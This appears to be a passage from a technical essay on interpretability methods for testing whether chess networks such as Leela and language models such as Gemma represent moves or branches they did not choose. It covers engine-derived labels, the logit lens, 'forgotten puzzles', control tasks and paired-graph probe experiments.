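The researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles and removed the easy ones, in which a much smaller network assigned more than 10% probability to any of the solving player's moves. They also removed the puzzles that Leela fails, which left roughly 22,500. The labels therefore matched Leela's choices, and the lines it rejected had no labels.

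Jenner and colleagues used this filter because when Leela fails a puzzle, it may still be looking ahead along some other line, but that would be hard to demonstrate without knowing which line. They list as a limitation that they studied one line per position and did not test whether Leela compares several.

A more recent study selects its positions in a similar way. In a series of forum posts from 2026, Litman examines how Maia 3, a network that imitates human chess players, represents knight forks, which are moves where a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. The positions come from games in which the player played the fork, and Litman notes that this may exclude harder-to-find forks. This selection also excludes forks that a player saw and rejected.

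### Asking an engine for several lines

An engine normally reports one line, the principal variation. The MultiPV setting makes it report the $k$ best first moves, each with its own line and score. The standard protocol for chess engines, quoted by xr_a_y in *multipv UCI question*, requires the engine to send all $k$ lines together. The python-chess library returns a record for each line, with fields for the moves, score, search depth and rank (*Source code for chess.engine*). Leela's full engine, which includes the search, has had this setting since 2018, according to a reply to Hanan (2018) in *analyzing chess positions with lc0*.

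Suppose a researcher asks for three lines in a position with White to move and gets these made-up results, with scores in pawns:

| Rank | First move | Reply | Third move | Score | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knight to g6 | Pawn takes g6 | Rook to h4 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Queen to e7 | Rook to f8 | Queen takes b7 | +0.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | Bishop to e4 | Pawn to f5 | Bishop to d5 | +0.3 | 4.7 |

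The researcher can turn these lines into labels for squares as follows:

1. Run the network once on the position and store the activations of all 64 squares.
2. For each line, write down the squares where the first and third moves land. Here the pairs are g6 and h4, e7 and b7, and e4 and d5.
3. Make one training example per line. The probe receives the first square of the pair and has to pick the second from all 64.
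4. Attach the line's rank and score gap to the example, and mark whether the network would play its first move.

Jenner and colleagues took the destination square of the first move from Leela's choice. Here the researcher supplies that square, and so can ask about any line. The probe has no other information about which line is meant, so if two first moves land on the same square, it gets the same input with two different answers. The researcher then has to add the square the piece came from or leave those pairs out.

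Rank alone is a poor label because the second-best move may be as good as the best or may lose the game. The gap between the engine's scores for the two moves distinguishes these cases. A researcher can use it to test whether the network represents near-equal alternatives better than clearly worse ones. But a gap of one pawn matters a lot in an even position and very little when one side is already winning easily. Gaps in the estimated chance of winning, which some engines also report, are easier to compare across positions.

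The researcher also has to choose the number of lines, $k$. If a position has only one legal move, the engine can return only one line, whatever the value of $k$. *Principal Variation Search and MultiPV*, a discussion among engine programmers, mentions using a margin instead of a fixed number, so that the engine would report only moves that score close to the best. With a margin of one pawn, the example above would have no alternatives. Extra lines also take search time. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, comes with the advice that asking for more than one line weakens the best move it finds, so a careful researcher would find the main line in a separate search.

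### Values for every legal move, and visit counts

A researcher can also have the engine evaluate every legal move. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used Stockfish's evaluations of moves to train a transformer that plays without search. As probe labels, such values also cover bad moves, including tempting ones that a short list of good lines would omit. They also make it easier to find decoys. For an unplayed move that the network may have considered, the researcher can look for another move by the same kind of piece with nearly the same value.

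Search programs leave a different kind of record, the number of times they visited each move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's search decides what to examine next. At each position, it follows the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{T}}{1 + n_a}.$$

$Q_a$ is the average value of the positions the search has examined after that move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P_a$ is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, and $n_a$ is the number of times the search has visited it. $T$ is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits.

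Suppose a position has 100 visits so far and $c$ is 1.75. One move has a network probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 1.75 × 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.24. Another has a network probability of 0.05, four visits and an average value of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 + 1.75 × 0.05 × 10/5, or about 0.48. The search visits the second move next, although the network gave it a tenth of the first move's probability.

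If an engine visits a move 300 times and then plays something else, the search considered that move and rejected it. For the engine as a whole, visit counts are therefore close to the missing record of which moves it considered. But they don't show what the policy network computes in its single pass, before any search. A small count can also mean very little, because in the searches that produce Leela's training data, every legal first move gets at least one visit in practice.

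### Why an engine's list differs from the network's

An engine's lines show what a strong searcher finds, and this can differ from what the network considered in two ways.

The engine may find a good move that the network never represented, such as a quiet retreat that works only because of what happens eight moves later. A probe trained to decode that line from the network's activations will fail. The failure would show that the engine calculates further ahead than the network, but not whether the network represents alternatives in general.

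The engine's list of the top three or five lines may also leave out a move that the network considered, such as a tempting queen sacrifice that fails to a quiet reply. The engine would rank the sacrifice near the bottom because it loses the queen for nothing.

A successful probe also needs careful interpretation, because strong lines often consist of checks and captures, which leave the opponent few replies. Once we know the first move of such a line, the third may be easy to guess from the board. The comparisons with the raw board, a random network and decoys therefore matter even more here.

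### Contrasting chosen lines with unchosen ones

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) directly used unchosen lines from a search in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and, like Leela, combines a network with a search. They wanted to find ideas behind its plans that human players might not know.

For a given position, they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and a sub-par line from the same search, which they identified by its lower value or visit count. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred the first line because it contained more of some concept, such as active pieces. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of the other. The concept is a list of weights $v$ that solves

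$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

The term $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small drives most weights to zero, so the concept uses few activations. The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as the other line at every step up to $T$. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

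Taken literally, the problem has a useless solution: if every weight is zero, both lines score zero and all the constraints hold. A working version must rule this out, for example by requiring a minimum difference between the scores. Suppose the network has two activations and the minimum difference is 1. The preferred line has activations (2, 1) and then (3, 1), while the other has (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The differences are (1, 0) and (2, −1). The first difference requires the weight on the first activation to be at least 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are (1, 0).

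Many possible concepts fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added further sub-par lines that branch off at later points. They then tested whether each concept could help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the full version, and discarded the 97.6% that failed. Four leading grandmasters who studied positions based on the remaining concepts got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

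Unlike chosen-only labels, these labels include lines that AlphaZero examined but did not choose. However, $z_t^-$ comes from running the network on a position further down the unchosen line, so it doesn't show that the network represented that line when its input was the original board. It only shows how the network represents the later position when given that position as input.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended this approach to Leela. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. Poupart gave it the activations from the starting position joined to those from a later position, which came from either an optimal or a suboptimal line. The features fall into two groups, common features $c$ and distinguishing features $d$, and training adds the penalty

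$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|c^+ - c^-\|_1 + \|d^+ \odot d^-\|_1\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term is small if the common features are the same for both lines. The second is small if no distinguishing feature is active for both.

The separation didn't work well. A linear classifier trained to tell optimal from suboptimal lines had an F1 score of 0.57 with the distinguishing features and 0.54 with the common ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. The features therefore contained little information about which line was better, although Poupart found some that seemed to relate to ideas such as rook threats.

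### Reading a move from a middle layer

The logit lens can find candidate moves that the network favoured at some point. It passes the activations after a middle layer through the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. For a chess network, this gives a probability for every legal move at every layer. The method involves no training, so it needs no labels and is not biased towards the move the network finally plays.

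In many transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total that the output stage reads, so the output stage can easily be applied to the total at an earlier layer. Leela also rescales the total after each addition, so a middle layer's activations are not in the form its output stage needs. Sandmann and colleagues solved this by setting the outputs of all later layers to zero while keeping the rescaling. They avoided the tuned lens, a popular alternative that learns an adjustment for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the final output. This training penalizes any disagreement between a middle layer and the final choice, so it has the same problem as chosen-only labels.

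To check that the readings made sense, the researchers had the layers play chess against each other. Readings taken before the first layer had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 351. The rating rose to 993 at layer 5 and only to 1082 at layer 10, then climbed to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. (Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.) The middle layers have recognizable preferences but play at a beginner's level.

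Litman used the same lens on Maia 3. The score of the knight fork jumped after the attention part of block 5 in 92% of positions, while the score of the second-best move jumped there in 18%. Litman then removed the enemy queen, so the knight move gave check but no longer forked anything. The move remained the network's top choice in only 172 of 500 positions, but its score still jumped at the same place in about 71%. So in at least 37% of positions, the score jumped for a move that the network did not rank first. Litman's early follow-up tests suggest that this part of the network handles strong knight moves in general, not forks in particular.

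### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which the right move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the output. They call these forgotten puzzles. In one example, White can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen with a capture on c8. The network's top-ranked move in the output is instead a capture on a7, which leaves White about 4.6 pawns behind according to Stockfish.

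| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes c8, winning | 35.1% | 48.7% | 42.6% | 61.5% | 54.1% | 28.7% |
| Queen takes a7, losing | 58.4% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 12.4% | 23.1% | 63.7% |

The researchers collected such puzzles from the database that Jenner and colleagues used, with a similar difficulty filter. They kept puzzles in which the right first move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the output. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, given the position just before that move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same difficulty filter gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move (one that neither captures nor gives check).

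A middle layer could favour the right move just because it is a capture. Early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the forgotten solutions start with one. In the example above, the two captures together have more than 90% of the probability at layer 0, long before the network could have calculated a checkmate. With more than a dozen readings, at least one layer is likely to favour a winning capture by chance. The researchers therefore looked for signs that the network had also calculated what would follow.

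They trained bilinear probes to predict the third move of the forgotten solutions. Because the network chose a different first move, they supplied the correct first square instead of taking it from the network's choice. Probe accuracy reached 79% at the best layer, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles rather than a weaker representation.

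This probe reads the continuation of a line the network didn't play, using labels that don't depend on the network's choice. That contradicts the strong claim that a rejected line leaves nothing for a probe to find. However, each position supplied only one line, and the researchers didn't test decoys, so the probe might do almost as well on the third move of any forcing line, including one that never ranked first at any layer. A researcher could also train the probe on solved puzzles alone, then test it on forgotten ones. If it still worked, that would be good evidence that the network represents played and unplayed lines in the same way.

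### Does the network use the forgotten line?

Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the activation patching from the earlier work on Leela. They patched the square where the third move lands and, for comparison, random squares, and measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct first move. They counted look-ahead as present if the effect at the third move's square was larger than 95% of the effects at random squares. About 5% of puzzles would pass this test if the third move's square were no more important than any other, but 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching passed.

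Information about the third move therefore affects the probability of a first move that the network doesn't play. But the patch lowers the probability of a move that was already less likely than another, so it doesn't show that the information affected which move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues got closer to this by interfering with one attention head, a part of the network that moves information between squares. Jenner and colleagues had found that this head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. Sandmann and colleagues cut that connection in 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led at layer 13. The right move lost its lead at that layer in 29.9% of them. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same head had this effect in 9.8%. When they also cut the matching connection in a second head, the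 right move lost its lead in 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they cut each head's strongest other connection.

So in a substantial minority of these puzzles, the right move ranked first at layer 13 partly because the network had looked ahead. The researchers treat the figures as lower bounds, because the same information can reach the first move's square by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, it isn't clear whether the right move ranked first because of look-ahead or a bias toward captures and checks.

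### What the network's evaluation shows

Leela has a second output, the value head, that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's preferred move. This does not necessarily show that the network had identified the correct move as better when it chose the other one.

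But the value head makes this comparison only after the network runs again on the position each move leads to, where the win may be much easier to detect. The result has the same limit as a label from a forced first move.

On the puzzle position itself, the value head doesn't see a win. Sandmann and colleagues report these averages:

| Puzzles | Chance of winning, before the move | Chance of winning, after the correct move |
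|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

For forgotten puzzles, the value head's estimate before the move is 21.6%. This is close to 23.0%, the average chance of winning after each legal move, weighted by the probability the policy gives that move. The correct move contributes 12.8 percentage points of that average, more than half, because the policy gives it an average probability of 16.9% and the chance of winning after it is about 76%. The network's evaluation of the original position therefore reflects the correct move, but only about as much as we'd expect from the small probability the policy still gives it.

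When the researchers ran the Leela search that produces the network's training data on these positions, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had been in the training data, the network would have learned to play the solution. The engine's label for the best move is therefore reliable, even though the network's own output favors a different move.

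### Recovering the forgotten move

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers drop the right move because they prefer safe play. They took measures of ideas such as king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a measure:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m,$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the measure. If a layer gives 70% to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 30% to one that removes 20, the result is 7 − 6, or 1 point. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, and later ones increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

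To test whether this preference was responsible, the researchers changed the network's activations as it ran. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in the layer 13 activations that most increased the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations at all 64 squares in the opposite direction, by half their average size. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the direction or strength of the shift.

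On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the change led the network to solve 519 new ones but lose 129 that it had previously solved. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, well above the results for random directions. This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves helps suppress the correct move.

This is weaker evidence that the network already had the whole solution. In the same set of 10,000, the change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those in which the right move had never ranked first at any layer. Steering a network towards aggressive moves will solve some puzzles whose answer is an aggressive move, and 98.3% of forgotten solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The researchers checked whether their measures of safety only identified such moves. Three of the four measures worked better than they would have if that were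 all they did, but the kind of move did explain part of the effect.

Steering also changes the network's move preferences in general rather than targeting a particular line, so it can't show that information about the third move restored the first. Patching the representations of two rival branches would be a more direct test.

### Combining engine lines with middle-layer readings

A researcher could use the engine to judge how good an unplayed move is and the logit lens to judge whether the network ever favoured it. This gives four kinds of unplayed move:

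| | Led at a middle layer | Low at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Good according to the engine | Forgotten solution | Good move the network may have overlooked |
| Bad according to the engine | Tempting move the network dropped | Possible decoy |

The probe should be given the first move of each line and predict the third. If it only had to predict whether the first move ranked highest at a middle layer, it could succeed by copying the network's output stage, which produced that label.

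The comparison between columns matters most. If the probe reads third moves equally well in both, the probe may be working them out from the board, or the network may compute continuations for moves it never favours. If the probe does better for moves that led at a middle layer, and the lines in both columns are equally predictable from the board, the extra information is specific to moves the network favoured. Sandmann and colleagues tested their probe on forgotten solutions but didn't compare them with moves that never led at any layer, although their set of 10,000 puzzles includes solutions of that kind.

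The lens can also miss moves that the network considered, because it finds a move only if the middle layer stores its preference in a form that the output stage can decode. A network might work out the refutation of a tempting sacrifice in some other form, without the sacrifice ranking first at any layer. The sacrifice would then appear in the right-hand column with the decoys.

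## How can a probe name the unchosen branch without reading it from the agent's decision state?

Unlike labels from executed moves, labels from a solver or an engine don't train a probe to ignore rejected routes. But a probe trained on solver or engine labels can name a rejected route correctly even if the decision state (the activations recorded just before the agent answers) contains nothing specific to that route. The probe may have memorised its examples, or computed the route from a description of the maze that is still present in the activations. If there are only two routes, it can also identify the chosen one and name the other. Sion had this last problem with a language model, then redesigned the experiment to remove it.

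### Memorised labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, the tests with random labels mentioned earlier, for probes that read grammar from a language model's activations. When the real task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might have tag 12 and "run" tag 31 in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

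| Probe and task | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, parts of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, parts of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear, grammatical links between words | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Small neural network, grammatical links | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the neural network probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. The bilinear probe, the type used on Leela and in Sion's experiments, also memorises a lot. Smaller probes memorise less. When Hewitt and Liang cut the neural network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity on parts of speech rose to 16.6 and its accuracy barely changed.

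A control task has to test for the specific shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. In a study of rejected routes, a researcher could shuffle labels among routes of equal length.

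Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise its labels, so they would not detect one that calculates the unchosen branch by tracing routes through a stored copy of the maze. Such a probe would do badly on random labels, because they follow no rule it could learn, and it would therefore look selective.

### Random networks

A probe can also succeed because of the network's architecture. Even with random weights, a network mixes its inputs into many combinations, and a probe can often find a useful one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test on the language model BERT in which linear probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

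To get a p-value from such a comparison, the researcher counts the random copies that do at least as well as the trained network, adds one, and divides by the number of copies plus one. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports an even closer match between trained and untrained networks. In a network that builds drug molecules step by step, probes read every chemical property tested about as well from an untrained copy as from the trained network.

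If the probe does clearly better on the trained network, training has made the information easier to read. This is still weak evidence that the network considered the routes it rejected, because training might lead a network to store the whole maze more clearly without working out any route through it.

### Baselines that see only the input

An input-only baseline predicts from the input alone, without activations. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such baselines in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* to study how far ahead language models anticipate events in the stories they write. Their probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a baseline using only how often each type occurs overall. But they beat both of the main text-based predictors only for the very next event, so the story so far could account for their success on later ones. Similarly, *Why2Speak* (2026),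 which studies when models decide to intervene, found that before the model reasons, probes do only slightly better than a classifier based on word counts. The paper therefore doesn't treat the probes' success as evidence that the model has already decided.

These comparisons need a good text predictor, because a weak one makes any probe look impressive. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as measuring how much information the activations contain. On that view, learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can. But by that measure, if the prompt describes the maze, the activations would nearly always contain every route. The probe needs to test whether the network has already done some of the work of finding those routes, so the earlier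 reason for keeping probes small still applies.

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can also hide a real result. Suppose a probe can correctly predict 80 cases out of 100 from text features, and only the other 20 from activations. If we ignore lucky guesses, the difference is 20 − 80 = −60 points, and the activation probe looks useless. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead gives one probe both the baseline features and the activations, then subtracts the score of a probe that has the features alone. In this example, the difference is 100 − 80 = 20 points, which is what the activations add.

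### A preregistered test on small graphs

Sion ran the first test on the two-branch graphs described earlier, with labels from an exact solver. The model reads a list of which states lead to which, along with the rewards at the ends of the branches. It then has to choose between A and B, the first actions on the two branches.

The original target was the last state on the unchosen branch. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 pilot graphs and found that this was always the state with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could name it without following any path. The new target was the second state on the unchosen branch of graphs four steps deep. A program could no longer find the target just by looking up the lowest reward, but it could still start from that state and work backwards.

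The model also had to be capable of the task, since a failed probe on a model that guesses would mean little. Three models got between 55% and 61% right on graphs two steps deep, below the 70% that Sion required of the first model tested. In a separate check, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it got all 60 right at that depth and 48 of 60 at four steps.

Sion's bilinear probe compared Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer with vectors for the names of six candidate states. These vectors came from the model's input vocabulary and were the same in every graph. Sion chose the layer and settings on one set of graphs, then fixed them and the criterion for success before running the probe once on a second set. The second set used entirely new state names, so memorised names could not help.

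The test used pairs of graphs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best action. A pair counted as correct only if the probe identified the target in both graphs. Independent random guesses among six candidates would succeed in 1/36 of pairs, or 0.028.

| Predictor | Share of 293 pairs with both right |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.020 |
| Probe given the average of the prompt's word vectors | 0.000 |
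| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.020 |
| Seven text features and the model's observed choice | 0.195 |
| Locating the other four states, then guessing between the remaining two | about 0.020 |

The probe had to beat all four baselines but beat only the one based on word vectors. It was right in about 6 pairs, compared with 57 for the predictor that used text features and the agent's choice. That predictor used no activations and traced no paths. A probe score of 0.15 would have been more than five times as good as guessing but still worse than a few surface cues.

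### Naming the unchosen state by elimination

To find out why the bilinear probe had failed, Sion tested whether it could name states on the chosen branch. It could not reliably name even the first state, which the prompt lists right next to the chosen action. Simple linear probes, however, read Gemma's choice from the activations with 0.97 to 1.00 accuracy. The bilinear probe's problem was matching the decision state to arbitrary names, so we can learn little about Gemma from its failure on the unchosen branch.

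Sion then replaced the fixed name vectors with Gemma's own activations from where each state appears in the prompt as a rule's destination. Accuracy on the first chosen state rose to about 0.96, and the probe now identified the unchosen target in both graphs for 69% of pairs. On its own, this would look like strong evidence that Gemma represents the branch it rejects.

Each graph has only two states that are two steps from the start, one on each branch. A probe that identifies the chosen state can name the other by elimination, without any information specific to the rejected branch. Sion built a control that first predicted the chosen state and then answered with the other one. It got 81.8% of pairs right, compared with 68.8% for the direct probe.

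The control succeeded by elimination, so the direct probe may have done the same, or it may have read the unchosen branch from the agent's decision state. Accuracy on this target can't show which, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Sion had already prepared a confirmatory test of the improved probe, but cancelled it for this reason.

### Pairs in which only the unchosen continuation switches

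The redesigned graphs have two possible continuations on the unchosen branch, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end. The probe has to say which of the two leads to the reward. In a simplified version with made-up labels, the model chooses action A, and the rejected branch starts at state K:

1. K leads to M. K leads to N.
2. M leads to P. N leads to Q.
3. P leads to a reward. Q is a dead end.

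In the paired world, line 2 reads "N leads to P. M leads to Q." The correct answer switches from M to N. The chosen action, the chosen branch, the set of labels and the number of times each label appears stay the same. In early versions, the answer could be inferred from the label counts, so Sion lengthened the dead-end chains until the counts matched.

The order of the lines also matters, because Gemma's activations at a word depend only on that word and the text before it. The probe represents M and N by their activations in line 1, before the change in line 2, so those activations are the same in both worlds. Sion checked 1,000 such pairs and found them identical bit for bit.

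A decoder that doesn't get the changed information can't score above 0.5 on these pairs. Let $x$ stand for everything it does get, which is the chosen action, the two candidate names and their activations. Since $x$ is the same in both worlds, a deterministic decoder $g$ gives the same answer $g(x)$ twice. The correct answers differ, so at most one of its two answers is right, and its accuracy over the pair is at most 1/2. A decoder that guesses, answering M with probability $q$ and N otherwise, has an expected accuracy of

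$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,q + (1-q)\,] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Elimination fails too, because the chosen branch is identical in both worlds. The decision state is the only probe input that Gemma computes after the changed line, so accuracy reliably above 0.5 must come from that state.

A score above 0.5 wouldn't show how the information got there. Gemma might have computed the branch forwards from K or backwards from the reward. It might also have carried over the changed rule in a form from which the probe could compute the rest.

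### Opposite guesses and the level of chance

Sion first planned to count a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds, with chance at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That figure holds only if the two guesses are independent, but it is commonly assumed. *Back to Square One* (2021), which scores language models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, also gives chance as falling from 50% to 25% when a model has to get both right.

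Suppose a probe has no information about which continuation leads to the reward, and gives different answers to the two worlds in a fraction $d$ of pairs. When its answers are the same, exactly one is right. When they differ, they are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Its paired success is therefore $d/2$, and its accuracy on single worlds is 0.5 whatever the value of $d$.

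| Uninformed probe | $d$ | Accuracy on single worlds | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both worlds | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Opposite answers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A probe might give opposite answers because it reacts to an irrelevant difference between the two prompts. In Sion's simulations, uninformed probes of this kind passed the test against 0.25 every time.

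The 0.25 threshold can also hide a real effect. If a probe gives different answers in only 20% of pairs but gets both right in 90% of those, its paired success is 0.18, below the supposed chance level. But its accuracy on single worlds is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, which is above chance.

Before recording activations for the new graphs, Sion changed the measure to accuracy on single worlds, with chance at 0.5. The revised significance test averages accuracy within each family of related graphs and subtracts 0.5. If the probe has no information, a family's result is as likely to be 0.1 above zero as 0.1 below. The test therefore flips the sign of each family's result at random, many times, and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the real one. In simulations with the false-alarm rate set at 2.5%, the test gave false alarms 2.5% of the time for independent guesses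 and 2.2% for opposite ones.

### Results with positive controls

In the first run on the redesigned graphs, the probe's accuracy on the unchosen continuation was 0.479. The probe failed its positive control, which was to name the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates. Its accuracy there was 0.399, below the 0.80 Sion had required in advance. Because the probe often missed the chosen state, its results couldn't show whether the activations contained the unchosen one, so Sion classed the run as inconclusive.

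Sion then added 3,000 worlds and chose the layer by how well the probe did on the positive control, without looking at the unchosen branch. The results on 200 new families were:

| What the probe had to name | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, from twelve candidates | 0.886 | 0.855–0.915 |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.720–0.795 |
| Continuation of the unchosen branch, candidate activations identical | 0.521 | 0.480–0.557 |
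| Continuation of the unchosen branch, candidate activations free to vary | 0.703 | 0.648–0.758 |

With identical candidate activations, the result for the unchosen branch was not significantly above 0.5 (p = 0.18).

In the last row, the changed rules came before the lines that supplied the probe's candidate activations. Gemma had already read where M and N each led when it reached those names, so their activations could include this information. Decoders without the decision state still did no better than chance on these pairs, scoring 0.445 with only the candidates and 0.487 with the chosen action added. The probe's 0.703 therefore seems to depend on combining the decision state with the candidates. However, Sion ran this comparison after seeing the main results and trained the controls on a mixture of pair types, so better controls might have narrowed the gap.

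By the definition used here, the 0.703 result is some evidence that Gemma represents the rejected branch. It is weak evidence that Gemma worked out anything about that branch while deciding, because part of the information may just be the rules themselves, recorded at the words where Gemma read them.

### How much the null result rules out

The interval around 0.521 rules out a large effect of the kind found for the chosen branch, at least for this probe and these graphs, but not a small one, such as a true accuracy of 0.54. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 families would have only a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, and decided not to run it. The result therefore remains exploratory. The earlier 0.020 came from a confirmatory test, but the probe used in that test turned out to be insensitive.

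The positive controls are also easier than the main test. The score of 0.756 for the chosen continuation comes from all types of graph, including pairs whose candidate activations differ. The fairest control would use the chosen branch with identical candidate activations. Sion found 26 families that met this condition and got an accuracy of 0.712, with an interval from 0.596 to 0.827. This suggests that the probe can read a continuation from the decision state when one is there, and that the chosen branch is easier to read from Gemma than the rejected one. But Sion selected these families afterwards, and the sample is small.

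The probe's accuracy on the first chosen state was still rising as Sion added training data, from 0.394 with about 218 worlds to 0.752 with 852. Information about the rejected branch could be weaker, and the probe could need even more examples to learn it.

Sion looked for the rejected branch only at the last token before the answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured activations across the whole prompt and did find more information about an unchosen correct route than about a dead end. Gemma could likewise represent the rejected branch at earlier positions and carry only a summary of it to the last token.

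To choose between A and B, a model needs the value of each branch but not the name of a state halfway along it. In the earlier graphs, Sion could read the difference between the two rewards from Gemma's activations with a score of about 0.93. Both rewards appear in the prompt, so this may reflect simple arithmetic on two numbers. Still, Gemma may represent the value of the rejected branch without keeping its route, and a probe for state names would not detect that value.

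These results come from one model, Gemma, which chose correctly in roughly 72% of the redesigned graphs. Sion analysed only these correct choices, but a model might represent the other branch more strongly when it is about to choose wrongly. Even a clear positive result would not have shown that Gemma used the information to choose.

### A checklist for probes of unchosen options

1. Try to find the answer with a simple program that reads only the input. If it succeeds, change the target.
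2. Confirm that the agent can do the task well enough for its choices to mean something.
3. Run the same probe on random labels and on at least 20 networks with random weights.
4. Give a second probe the input features alone, and check what the activations add to them.
5. Build a control that identifies the chosen option and names whatever is left.
6. Include pairs in which the correct unchosen option switches while the choice and the candidate representations stay the same. Check numerically that they do.
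7. Simulate probes with no information, including some that give opposite answers within a pair, and take the level of chance from them.
8. Test the probe on something known to be in the activations, under the same restrictions as the main test, and use that result to choose the layer.
9. Work out in advance how small an effect the sample could detect, and keep one set of examples unopened until the probe is final.

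## Does changing the representation of an unchosen option change the choice?

In some chess positions, changing the representation of one move makes Leela more likely to play another. Cruz studied puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves similar probabilities. Altering the activations at a square that one move's continuation would reach often made Leela favour the other move. This is fairly direct evidence that Leela uses information about where an unplayed move leads. But the puzzles were all close decisions, and part of the effect arises because probabilities must add up to one.

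### Information that a network stores but doesn't use

A probe can read information that a network didn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the networks choose among the three answers. Probes still read the tense of new sentences from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probes did about as well on networks trained on equally large samples of mixed tenses.

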